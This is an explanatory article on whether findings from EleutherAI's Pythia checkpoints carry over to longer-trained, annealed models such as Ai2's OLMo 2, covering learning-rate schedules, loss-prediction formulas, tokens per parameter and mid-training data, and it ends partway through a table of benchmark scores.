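# Do findings from Pythia checkpoints hold for modern language models trained longer and with annealing?

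## How the Pythia and OLMo 2 training recipes differ

Pythia is a suite of language models that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023 for studying how such models develop during training. OLMo 2 is a later family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which wanted models that perform well and that outsiders can study. Both come with their training data, training code and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Most developers publish only the finished model, if anything. Much of what researchers know about how language models develop comes from the Pythia checkpoints. Open models released since Pythia train on 13 to 50 times as much text, and many of them finish on specially selected data while the learning rate falls to zero. How well the older findings apply to these models has to be tested, and it varies by finding.

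### What checkpoints are for

A language model takes a run of text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which number from millions to many billions. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

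$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the text and *x<sub>t</sub>* is the token at position *t*. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 means the model assigns the right token a typical probability of about one in ten. At each training step, the software takes a batch of text, computes which way to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weights by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

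A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. Researchers can run the same test on many checkpoints to see when a skill appeared and whether it came gradually, which they can't learn by testing only the finished model. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) tested models on small multiplication problems and compared accuracy on the numbers most frequent in the training text with accuracy on the rarest. In the model with 2.8 billion parameters, given four worked examples, the gap grew from 12.6 points at step 13,000 to 66.0 points at the end of training. In the model with 160 million parameters, it grew only from 2.8 to 8.6 points.

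Checkpoints also let researchers test how changing the training data affects a model. In the same paper, the team went back to a point 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text, and resumed training with the data otherwise unchanged. The retrained models scored lower on two tests of gender stereotyping. Such an experiment needs the exact order of the training data as well as the weights.

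### Pythia and its repeated runs

The 2023 Pythia suite has eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile, a curated collection of English text, and once on a copy of it without near-duplicates. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, or 299.9 billion tokens. The deduplicated copy has only 207 billion tokens, so the models trained on it went through it about one and a half times.

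EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints per Pythia model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The close early spacing is useful because the models change a good deal in the first billion tokens. Every model saw the data in the same order, so at step 50,000 the smallest and the largest have trained on exactly the same text. A difference between them cannot come from the data, but it can come from the peak learning rate, which Biderman and colleagues set about eight times higher for the 70M model than for the 12B.

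The learning rate followed a cosine schedule, rising briefly and then falling along half a cosine wave to a planned end, which in Pythia is a tenth of the peak. In the first version of the suite, it fell to zero for the 6.9B and 12B models but stopped at a tenth of the peak for the smaller ones. EleutherAI retrained the whole suite under one rule, replaced the old files in March 2023 and reran the paper's analyses. The findings held, which is mild evidence that they do not depend on whether the learning rate falls from a tenth of its peak to zero. This evidence covers only the paper's own case studies, and most of what people now cite from Pythia came later and from other groups.

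A single run per size can't show how much of a curve is due to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs, with nine new random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and about 7,000 new checkpoints. A new seed changes both the starting weights and the way the software packs documents into training sequences. The curves were very similar across seeds, except for two 410M runs that had sudden spikes in the loss.

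On individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The averages were more stable, so a Pythia finding about average behaviour is probably not an accident of one seed, at least up to 410M parameters. Nobody has comparable repeat runs for the larger Pythia models.

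### OLMo 2

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes models with nominal sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, plus a 1B model used mainly for experiments. Each is trained in two stages. The first, pretraining, takes at least 90% of the computation and uses a mix of about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of it web text. The second, mid-training, uses filtered web pages, academic and encyclopedic text, question-and-answer data and a large share of synthetic mathematics.

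Ai2 labels these parts stage 1 and stage 2 in its file names. They need not coincide with developmental stages, which are stretches of training in which a model shows a distinct pattern of behaviour or internal structure.

OLMo 2's pretraining uses a cosine schedule that, like Pythia's, is set to lower the learning rate to a tenth of its peak, but Ai2 stopped two of the schedules early. Ai2 planned the 7B schedule for 5 trillion tokens and stopped it at about 4 trillion, when the learning rate was roughly 19% of its peak. The 32B schedule stopped at about 6 trillion of a planned 6.5 trillion tokens, near 11% of the peak, and the 13B schedule ran to its planned end. Mid-training then lowers the learning rate linearly to zero. Annealing means lowering the learning rate to or near zero at the end of training, whether or not the data changes, but OLMo 2 also changes its data during this stage.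 Because a falling learning rate lowers the loss even on unchanged data, comparing checkpoints from before and after mid-training does not separate the effect of annealing from the effect of the new data.

The released OLMo 2 weights for the 7B, 13B and 32B models are averages of several mid-training runs, a method called checkpoint averaging, or "souping" in Ai2's term. For the 7B, Ai2 started three runs of 50 billion tokens from the same checkpoint, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the resulting weights. For the 13B and 32B, it averaged four runs, three of 100 billion tokens and one of 300 billion. The 1B comes from a single mid-training run. A finished Pythia model is the last checkpoint of its run, with no averaging.

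### Everything else that changed

Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in many ways besides the length of training and how it ends, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret.

| | Pythia | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The Pile | Over 95% web text, then a selected mix |
| Tokenizer | GPT-NeoX-20B, built on the Pile | Based on OpenAI's cl100k, with a larger vocabulary |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm | RMSNorm on the outputs of attention and feedforward layers, and on queries and keys |
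| Attention and feedforward layers | In parallel | One after the other |
| Context length | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| Tokens per step | 2.1 million at every size | 2.1 million (1B), 4.2 million (7B), 8.4 million (13B, 32B) |
| Peak learning rate | 0.001 (70M) to 0.00012 (12B) | 0.0004 (1B), 0.0003 (7B), 0.0009 (13B), 0.0006 (32B) |
| Final learning rate | 10% of peak | Zero |
| Checkpoints before step 1,000 | 11 | Few or none after step 0 |

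Pythia and OLMo 2 use different tokenizers, so their losses per token are not comparable and their token counts are only roughly comparable. The effect on test scores looks small. Walsh and colleagues trained a 1B model on 100 billion tokens with the old OLMo tokenizer, which is similar to Pythia's, and then with the new one. The average score on a set of multiple-choice tasks rose from 59.8 to 60.6.

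Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a workable range. Ai2 changed it for OLMo 2 because an earlier OLMo had loss spikes. The change matters most for findings about internal structure, because it directly affects the size of the quantities those studies measure.

Architecture can affect how many tokens a model needs to reach a given level of performance. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) changed the architecture of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, while keeping the training configuration as close to the original as possible. The new 7B model reached the same loss on web text as OLMo 3 with 35% fewer tokens, and the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. So if one model learns a skill in half the tokens another needs, data or schedule is not necessarily the cause. An architectural change also need not affect every measure equally, since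 the savings here differed between loss and MMLU.

The number of tokens per training step depends on batch size, which is larger in most OLMo 2 models than in Pythia. A thousand steps cover 2.1 billion tokens in every Pythia model and in the OLMo 2 1B, for which Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* model card pairs step 140,000 with 294 billion tokens. They cover 4.2 billion tokens in the OLMo 2 7B and 8.4 billion in the two largest OLMo 2 models. An event at two billion tokens therefore falls near step 1,000 in Pythia and near step 240 in the OLMo 2 32B. Comparing papers that report only steps requires converting the steps to tokens first.

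Pythia and OLMo 2 models that have trained on the same number of tokens can be at very different points in their learning rate schedules. Pythia's whole run of 300 billion tokens is about 8% as long as the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B. At 300 billion tokens, Pythia's learning rate has dropped to a tenth of its peak, while OLMo 2 7B's is still at about 99% of its peak. Comparing the finished Pythia-6.9B with OLMo 2 7B at that point therefore controls for size and amount of text, but leaves a tenfold difference in relative learning rate.

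Checkpoint spacing limits what researchers can test. In its code repository, Ai2 promises checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps, but the public files are less regular. In *Stage clarifications* on Hugging Face, the user Neelectric listed 7B checkpoints at steps 150, 600, 700, 850 and 900 and found several later ones missing. An Ai2 employee replied that there is no strict 1,000-step rule.

Ai2 later repeated the beginning of training for the 1B model and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps up to step 37,000. According to Ai2's model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, this rerun is not identical to the original. The rerun has no checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000, where Pythia has ten, so claims about the first two billion tokens are hard to check on OLMo 2.

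OLMo 2 also lacks repeated pretraining runs with different seeds, since its runs that differ only in data order cover mid-training. *A tour of data, eval, and scaling language models with Olmo* (Heineman, 2026) offers a partial substitute, reporting on ten 1B models with different seeds and data orders. The variation between seeds correlated with the variation between neighbouring checkpoints of one run, so the variation within a single run gives some idea of how much another seed might have changed the results.

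### Newer open models

OLMo 3 extends the OLMo 2 pattern. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-training on 100 billion, and then a third stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. The mid-training data now includes instructions and written-out reasoning, which makes the end of base training more like post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow. Ai2 released the intermediate checkpoints for OLMo 3 as well.

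SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens) and Apertus (8 billion, 15 trillion) depart further from Pythia. Both use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate constant for most of training and lowers it only near the end. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) follows the checkpoints of both models. In SmolLM3 the learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens. The two models are valuable because the amount of training grows at a constant learning rate for most of the run, which never happens under a cosine schedule.

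None of these families replaces Pythia as a controlled set of sizes, but Ai2 has now built one for that purpose, called Olmicro. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents five models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, trained with one recipe and released with public checkpoints. *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, reports 1,707 checkpoints and repeats the technical report's criticisms of Pythia, whose 12B model scores at chance on MMLU and below 5% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The finished OLMo 2 7B scores 63.7 on MMLU and 67.5 on GSM8K. Some modern skills, then, never appear in Pythia, so its checkpoints cannot show how they develop. Olmicro came out on 30 November 2026, too late for the studies that the comparison with Pythia currently relies on.

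### Tokens per parameter

A small model needs less text than a large one, so the usual measure of how long a model has trained is tokens per parameter rather than total tokens. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind estimated that, for a fixed amount of computation, training on roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss. Training far beyond this compute-optimal ratio is called overtraining, which is different from overfitting, a failure to generalise from the training data. Developers overtrain on purpose because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

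| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 300 billion | 4,300 |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 |
| OLMo 2 1B | about 1.4 billion | 4.05 trillion | 2,800 |
| Apertus 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | 300 billion | 1,850 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 6.8 billion | 6.05 trillion | 890 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 300 billion | 730 |
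| OLMo 2 7B | about 7.3 billion | 4.05 trillion | 555 |
| OLMo 2 13B | about 13.7 billion | 5.6 trillion | 410 |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | 300 billion | 300 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | 210 |
| OLMo 2 32B | about 32 billion | 6.6 trillion | 205 |
| OLMo 3 32B | about 32 billion | 5.8 trillion | 180 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 300 billion | 110 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 300 billion | 43 |
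| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 300 billion | 25 |

The ratios are approximate. The OLMo 2 model sizes are estimated from the layer dimensions and computation figures published by Walsh and colleagues, because the official names give rounded sizes. The OLMo 2 token totals include every mid-training run whose weights were averaged, which raises the ratios by less than 10%. Which parameters are counted matters more for the smallest models. The model card *pythia-70m-v0* lists 70.4 million parameters for the 70M model, but only 18.9 million are outside the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. Counting only those 18.9 million, as EleutherAI recommends for most analyses, raises the model's ratio to nearly 16,000.

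Pythia-70M was trained on more tokens per parameter than any newer model in the table, and Pythia-160M on about as many as Apertus. Pythia-70M passes the compute-optimal point of 20 tokens per parameter before step 700 of 143,000, so nearly all of its checkpoints come from an overtrained model. Pythia-12B doesn't reach that point until around step 114,000.

Comparing Pythia with modern models is therefore not the same as comparing short training with long training. Findings from Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B could reflect undertraining, but those from Pythia-70M could not. For the small models, it is unclear whether a finding comes from long training or small size, because all Pythia models were trained on the same number of tokens, so the smaller ones saw more tokens per parameter. OLMo 2 helps separate these two factors because its 7B model has a token-to-parameter ratio between those of Pythia-410M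 and Pythia-1B but is many times larger than either.

### Four things that can happen to a finding

When researchers look for a Pythia finding in a newer model, they may see the same pattern at about the same point in training, or they may see it earlier or later. Any claim about this timing has to state whether it measures training in tokens or as a fraction of the run, since an event can occur at the same token count in two models but at very different fractions of their runs. The finding may also change or disappear, with events occurring in a different order, an effect reversing, or nothing similar appearing.

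The remaining possibility is that the finding is an effect of the learning rate schedule. After Pythia's brief warmup, each later checkpoint has both more training and a lower learning rate, so either could cause a trend across checkpoints. Researchers can separate the two by changing the schedule while keeping the model and data fixed, then checking whether the trend changes. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did this for the degradation that occurs when a model's weights are stored at low precision, which earlier work had attributed to the amount of training data. They lowered the learning rate at different points in one training run, and the degradation was similar each time despite very different token counts.

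OLMo 2, like Pythia, pretrains with a cosine learning rate schedule, so a finding that appears in both could still be an effect of the schedule. If the finding also appears in SmolLM3 or Apertus during the long period when their learning rate is constant, that is stronger evidence that training itself produces the pattern.

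## What a falling learning rate does to a training run

Pythia and OLMo 2 both lower the learning rate along a cosine curve, but Pythia's curve spans 300 billion tokens and OLMo 2 7B's spans 5 trillion. The learning rate affects both how fast a model improves and how much random movement of the weights adds to its loss. So two checkpoints trained on the same number of tokens can differ in loss partly because they are at different points in their schedules.

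### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

A cosine schedule needs a planned length. After a short warmup to the peak, the learning rate follows this formula, which Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, give in an equivalent form:

$$\eta(t) = \eta_{\max}\left[\frac{1+r}{2}+\frac{1-r}{2}\cos\left(\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)\right]$$

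Here *η*(*t*) is the learning rate at step *t*, *η*<sub>max</sub> is the peak, *T* is the planned number of steps, and *r* is the final learning rate as a fraction of the peak, usually 0.1. If the batch size is constant, *t* and *T* can be measured in tokens instead.

At 300 billion tokens, Pythia has reached the end of its schedule (*t* = *T*), so the cosine is −1 and the learning rate is 10% of its peak. At the same token count, OLMo 2 7B is 6% of the way through its planned 5 trillion tokens (*t*/*T* = 0.06), so the cosine is 0.982 and the learning rate is 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.982, or 99.2% of its peak. Ai2 cut the schedule off at 4 trillion tokens, when the cosine is −0.809 and the learning rate is 18.6% of its peak.

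| Training tokens | Pythia, % of peak | OLMo 2 7B, % of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 75 billion | 87 | 100 |
| 150 billion | 55 | 99.8 |
| 225 billion | 23 | 99.6 |
| 300 billion | 10 (end) | 99 |
| 1 trillion | – | 91 |
| 2 trillion | – | 69 |
| 3 trillion | – | 41 |
| 4 trillion | – | 19 (cut off) |

The gap in learning rate is wider in absolute terms. Pythia-12B finishes at 0.000012, while OLMo 2 7B is at 0.000298 after the same number of tokens, about 25 times as high. A finished Pythia model is at 10% of its peak learning rate, and no pretraining checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B has fallen that far relative to its own peak. OLMo 2 7B reaches 10% only about halfway through mid-training, and by then the training data has changed too.

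A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule has no planned length until the developers decide to stop:

$$\eta(t) = \begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\, t/W & t < W\\ \eta_{\max} & W \le t < D\\ \eta_{\max}\, f\!\left(\dfrac{t-D}{T-D}\right) & D \le t \le T\end{cases}$$

In this formula, *t* is the number of steps since the start of training, *W* is the end of the warmup, *D* is the step where the decay begins, and *f* is a function that falls from 1 to a low value, often zero. With a linear decay to zero, *f*(*x*) = 1 − *x*. The decay typically takes the last 10% to 20% of the run. Researchers can also anneal any checkpoint between *W* and *D* in a short extra run called a cooldown branch.

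### Why the loss drops when the learning rate falls

Under WSD, the loss falls slowly for most of the run and then drops sharply once the decay begins. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this by picturing a landscape in which each point is a possible setting of the weights and the height of the ground is the loss. They conjecture that this landscape forms what they call a river valley, which is long and steep-sided, with a river at the bottom that runs gently downhill.

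Each training step is based on a single batch of text, so its direction is partly random. The random part pushes the weights up the sides of the valley, and a higher learning rate pushes them further. At a high constant learning rate, the weights bounce from side to side as they drift downstream, while at a low one they stay close to the river but drift slowly. When the learning rate falls at the end of a run, the weights settle near the river. This settling causes most of the sudden drop in loss, and most of the progress downstream has already happened by then.

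In a simplified setting, Wen and colleagues show that the expected loss after *k* steps is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[L_k] \approx L_{\text{river}}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\right) + \frac{d-1}{2}\,\sigma^2\,\eta_k$$

The first term is the height of the river at the point the weights have reached, which depends on the sum of all the learning rates so far. The second is the extra height above the river, which grows with the number of weights *d*, the variance *σ*² of the noise in each steep direction, and the current learning rate *η<sub>k</sub>*. Halving the learning rate halves this extra loss, whatever the model has learned. The proof assumes a straight river, a constant learning rate and plain stochastic gradient descent. For one decay curve, the same expression gives an upper limit, up to small error terms. The proof doesn't cover OLMo 2, which uses AdamW, an optimizer that rescales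 the step for each weight, so the formula is only a guide to how OLMo 2 behaves.

Wen and colleagues tested this picture on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained it at a constant learning rate, saved checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens, and measured the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss was lower in the middle than at either end, as expected if the two checkpoints sat on opposite sides of a valley. When they instead lowered the learning rate between 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss fell smoothly along the line from the first checkpoint to the second.

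In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) plotted the loss of a 210-million-parameter model along two directions in parameter space. One led from the checkpoint before the decay to the finished model, and the other followed ten ordinary training steps. The plots show a clear valley at the start of the decay, a fainter one in the middle, and a bowl by the end. They cover only two directions in a space with 210 million dimensions, but they agree with the interpolation test.

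Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep sides come from text whose continuation is uncertain. They built an artificial language in which nearly all residents of some cities have the same name, while names in other cities vary. They proved that, for this language, the loss curves more steeply for cities with more varied names. Researchers measure this kind of steepness as sharpness.

They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences from the artificial language, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one. The falling learning rate helped more for cities with varied names (a rank correlation of 0.39). For cities where the name was nearly certain, it gave a slightly higher loss on average than the constant one. If the same holds for ordinary text, annealing does not improve all predictions equally, and results on a test of facts with one right answer could improve less than the overall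 loss, or even get worse. This evidence comes from one small model and an artificial task.

A checkpoint's learning rate and loss also don't fully describe it. Wen and colleagues trained 600-million-parameter models on the Pile, Pythia's training text, for 50 billion tokens with either a cosine or a WSD-like schedule, then for another 50 billion with either schedule. Losses were similar at the halfway point, but the models that had started with the WSD-like schedule ended with lower losses, whichever schedule came second. They suspect that a long time at a low learning rate makes a model harder to train further. Pythia's learning rate is below a quarter of its peak for the last quarter of the run, so its late checkpoints may have this problem, though the experiment did not include them.

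### Predicting the loss from the whole schedule

The usual scaling laws predict the final loss from the amount of data and the size of the model. They do not apply to checkpoints partway through a cosine schedule, where the learning rate has not yet come down. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, proposed a formula that covers every step of a run:

$$L(s) = L_0 + A\,S_1^{-\alpha} - C\,S_2$$

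$$S_1=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\eta_i,\qquad S_2=\sum_{i=1}^{s}\sum_{k=1}^{i}(\eta_{k-1}-\eta_k)\,\lambda^{i-k}$$

*L*(*s*) is the loss on held-out text at step *s*, and *η<sub>i</sub>* is the learning rate at step *i*. *S*<sub>1</sub> is the sum of the learning rates up to step *s*, and *S*<sub>2</sub> measures how much annealing has happened by then. *L*<sub>0</sub>, *A*, *α* and *C* are positive constants fitted to loss curves, and *λ* is a number just below 1, which Tissue and colleagues set to 0.999.

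*S*<sub>2</sub> is a double sum because the loss responds to the learning rate with a delay. When Tissue and colleagues lowered the learning rate and then raised it again, the loss kept falling for some steps after the rate began to rise. In the formula, the effect of each cut in the learning rate therefore builds up gradually, over a few thousand steps when *λ* is 0.999. At a constant learning rate, *S*<sub>2</sub> is zero and the formula becomes an ordinary power law in the number of steps.

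They fitted the constants on two runs of a 594-million-parameter model, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine, each 20,000 steps long. The result was

$$L(s) = 2.628 + 0.429\,S_1^{-0.550} - 0.411\,S_2$$

They used these constants to predict the loss of 60,000-step runs under schedules they had not used for fitting, including WSD and one that repeatedly lowered the learning rate and raised it again. The average error was about 0.2%, or roughly 0.005 in loss.

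This model trains on about 240 billion tokens in 60,000 steps, which is close to the length of Pythia's run, so the fitted formula gives an idea of how much the schedule matters when comparing Pythia with OLMo 2. The table shows the formula's results for one model on one dataset at step 60,000, under schedules shaped like Pythia's and OLMo 2's and under WSD.

| Schedule up to step 60,000 | *S*<sub>1</sub> | *S*<sub>2</sub> | Predicted loss |
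|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine that ends here at 10% of peak, like Pythia's | 6.6 | 0.180 | 2.706 |
| Cosine that is 6% complete, like OLMo 2 7B's at 300 billion tokens | 12.0 | 0.002 | 2.737 |
| WSD, with a linear decay to zero over the last 6,000 steps | 11.4 | 0.167 | 2.672 |

The Pythia-like cosine run has a lower loss than the OLMo-like one, by 0.031, although its summed learning rate is only 55% as large. This advantage comes entirely from annealing, since without the annealing term the OLMo-like run's loss would be lower by 0.042. The WSD run, which keeps a high learning rate for most of training and then anneals, ends with a lower loss than both. Comparing raw checkpoints at equal token counts can therefore rank two models incorrectly.

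The formula also gives a loss of 2.706 if the Pythia-like cosine schedule decays to zero. That fits what EleutherAI found when it retrained the Pythia suite, where ending the learning rate at zero or at a tenth of its peak made no difference to the paper's findings.

Luo and colleagues tested Tissue's formula against their own on schedules that neither had been fitted to. For models of 25, 100 and 400 million parameters, Tissue's formula was off by an average of 0.0047, 0.0068 and 0.0071, and Luo's by 0.0039, 0.0038 and 0.0053. Repeating a run with another random seed changes the loss by about 0.001. Both formulas are accurate enough to detect a gap of 0.03.

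The two formulas differ mainly in how the loss behaves after a sudden cut in the learning rate. In Tissue's formula, the loss settles exponentially at its new level, while Luo and colleagues observed a slower approach that follows a power law. They also prove that optimizing the schedule under Tissue's formula gives a degenerate answer. Optimizing it under their own formula produced a schedule close to WSD, and in real training runs that schedule beat a cosine schedule by more than 0.02 in loss.

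Their formula fit 25-million-parameter models less well as they raised the peak learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.0006, and OLMo 2 13B has a higher peak of 0.0009. The main tests used small models, though both groups also fitted their formulas to published loss curves from the first generation of OLMo.

These fits have some theoretical support. In *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mathematically analysed a much simpler learning problem, measuring training time by the summed learning rate instead of by steps. In their result, the loss has one part that shrinks as the model learns and another made up of accumulated noise, with the noise from each step fading as training goes on. Their formula is nearly the same as Luo's after some rearrangement, and it also fitted the loss curves of language models with 0.1 to 1 billion parameters. *Scaling Collapse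 Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gets accurate predictions from a simpler model with one fitted constant, though on image data.

Annealing can lower the loss without changing the outcome of a comparison. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) adds a term of the same form as Tissue's to a scaling law for models that process images and text. Annealing narrowed the loss gap between its two architectures but did not change the paper's conclusion about them. Pythia findings may not all be as robust to annealing.

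### OLMo 2's experiments with the peak learning rate

Tissue's formula assumes a fixed peak learning rate, so it can't predict which peak is best. Walsh and colleagues trained variants of OLMo 2 7B with peaks of 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.0012 to compare them. They also tried 0.003, but abandoned it because the loss spiked repeatedly during warmup.

Higher learning rates gave a lower training loss at first, but lower rates gave a lower loss later. For rates of 0.0003 and 0.0006, this crossover came well after 200 billion tokens, which is late even compared with Pythia's full run of 300 billion. Someone choosing between the two rates after a test of 100 billion tokens, a large experiment by most standards, would have picked the wrong one for a long run.

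Walsh and colleagues then took each variant's checkpoint at 300 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 50 billion more. They repeated this over 100 billion tokens for the three variants with higher peak learning rates. Variants with higher peaks had worse loss before annealing, but annealing lowered their loss more, which almost exactly made up the difference. The three higher-peak variants ended with the same training loss, and the lowest-peak variant ended with a slightly worse one. The scores below are averages over nine multiple-choice tasks.

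| Peak learning rate | 300 billion tokens, then annealed over 50 billion | 300 billion tokens, then annealed over 100 billion | 2 trillion tokens, then annealed over 100 billion of selected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 62.5 | – | 73.8 |
| 0.0006 | 63.9 | 64.6 | 73.9 |
| 0.0009 | 64.1 | 64.5 | – |
| 0.0012 | 63.6 | 64.2 | – |

The higher peak learning rate was better early in training, the lower one was better later, and after annealing the choice hardly mattered. One exception was GSM8K, a school maths test, where the 0.0006 model scored 2.8 points higher than the 0.0003 model after annealing on selected data. Walsh and colleagues treat this difference as something to investigate further, not as a dependable result.

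The river valley picture explains half of this. A higher learning rate keeps the weights further up the valley's sides, so the loss falls more when the rate is lowered. But a higher rate should also carry the weights further downstream, leaving a clearly lower loss after annealing, and the high-rate runs had almost no such advantage. Walsh and colleagues say their result contradicts the common belief that the area under the learning rate curve matters. One possible reason for the missing advantage is that OLMo 2 normalises its queries and keys and penalises very large outputs. Earlier work found that both measures make a model less sensitive to the learning rate.

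Pythia's peak learning rates differ about eightfold between its smallest and largest models. If annealing removes most of the effect of the peak, those differences should matter less at the end of the run than in the middle, which is partly reassuring. However, Pythia uses neither of the two stabilising measures, and its learning rate stops at a tenth of the peak.

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a pattern that fits the crossover. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, at constant learning rates. The best learning rate was proportional to the number of tokens raised to the power −0.35, so with ten times as much data it was a little under half as high. They didn't anneal the runs used for this fit, so some of the advantage of a low learning rate may be that it causes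 less bouncing, and annealing would have removed that bouncing anyway.

### How the final decay affects the model

Two runs that both anneal the learning rate to zero can still produce different models. Dremov and colleagues started from one checkpoint and varied only the shape of the learning rate curve over the last 20% of training. The validation loss roughly followed that curve as it fell, and its final value differed between shapes.

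To see why, they ran each shape several times with the data in a different order and averaged the weights of the resulting models. They split the loss of a typical run into two parts, which they call bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the averaged model and a better model trained for longer. Variance is how much worse the individual runs are than the averaged model. Shapes that keep the learning rate high for longer have low bias and high variance, because the runs explore more and end up further apart. Shapes that drop early have high bias and low variance. The best results came from compromises, such as immediately cutting the learning rate to 70% of its constant value and then lowering it linearly to zero.

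The optimizer's settings mattered about as much as the shape of the decay. AdamW has two parameters that control how far back it averages over past gradients. Raising them from 0.90 and 0.95 to about 0.97 and 0.985 during the decay made the worst shape about as good as the best shape had been with the lower values.

The trade-off matters for OLMo 2 because Ai2 averages several mid-training runs. Dremov and colleagues found that averaging helped every shape, and that the high-variance shapes did best after averaging, though not individually. But a single longer run with the same total computation beat every average of four runs. Their base model had 210 million parameters and finished training at 3.4 billion tokens, about 16 per parameter, so it was far from overtrained. They suggest that the averaged models may have been undertrained and that the gap could close in longer runs.

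Annealing also changes which training text a model predicts best. Before the decay, the model predicted its most recent batches clearly better than other training text. Afterwards, this advantage was weaker for the very last batches, because the learning rate was close to zero when the model trained on them and they hardly changed the weights. A memorisation study that compares a mid-run OLMo 2 checkpoint with a finished Pythia model could mistake this difference for an effect of longer training.

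All these measurements concern the loss. Dremov and colleagues also looked at how the model's internal features changed during the decay, but reached no useful conclusions.

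## What mid-training adds to OLMo 2

When OLMo 2 7B finished pretraining, it solved 24.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. After mid-training, the released model solved 67.5%. Its MMLU score rose only from 59.8 to 63.7. Mid-training, a stage Pythia lacks, combined annealing, new data and checkpoint averaging, and any of them could have contributed to these gains.

### The Dolmino mix

Ai2 calls its mid-training data the Dolmino mix and made versions with 50, 100 and 300 billion tokens. The smallest version, which Ai2 used for the 1B and 7B models, is 47% web text, 21% maths and 17% instructions with answers. The remaining 15% is Wikipedia, academic papers and answers from the Stack Exchange forums. The web text comes from the same collection as in pretraining, but Ai2 kept only pages that scored well on two automatic filters, one for similarity to explanations and answered instructions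 and one for educational value.

Most of the maths is synthetic, and Ai2 aimed much of it at GSM8K after seeing the pretrained model do poorly on that benchmark. The largest part, 6.5 billion of 10.7 billion tokens, began as short word problems with solutions in Python code. Ai2 used the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rewrite them as discussions and worked solutions in plain English. Smaller parts include problems written by GPT-4o, simple sums such as 77 × 14 = 1078, the GSM8K training questions, and copies of those questions with the numbers changed. Text from maths sources made up only about 0.6% of the pretraining mix.

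Ai2 averaged four runs each for the 13B and 32B models. Three of the four used 100 billion tokens each, twice as many as each of the 7B's runs. Their batches were also twice as large, so the number of training steps was the same.

### Which scores rise and which barely move

Walsh and colleagues report scores on ten tests for each model before and after mid-training.

| Test | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
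|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 3.3 → 43.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 | 37.3 → 75.1 | 56.2 → 78.8 |
| DROP (questions about a paragraph) | 25.1 → 34.0 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 57.2 → 74.3 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 16.1 → 20.8 | 29.0 → 36.9 | 34.6 → 46.7 | 40.6 → 50.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 26.1 → 51.3 | 72.6 → 79.8 | 80.2 → 83.5 | 88.7 → 90.4 |
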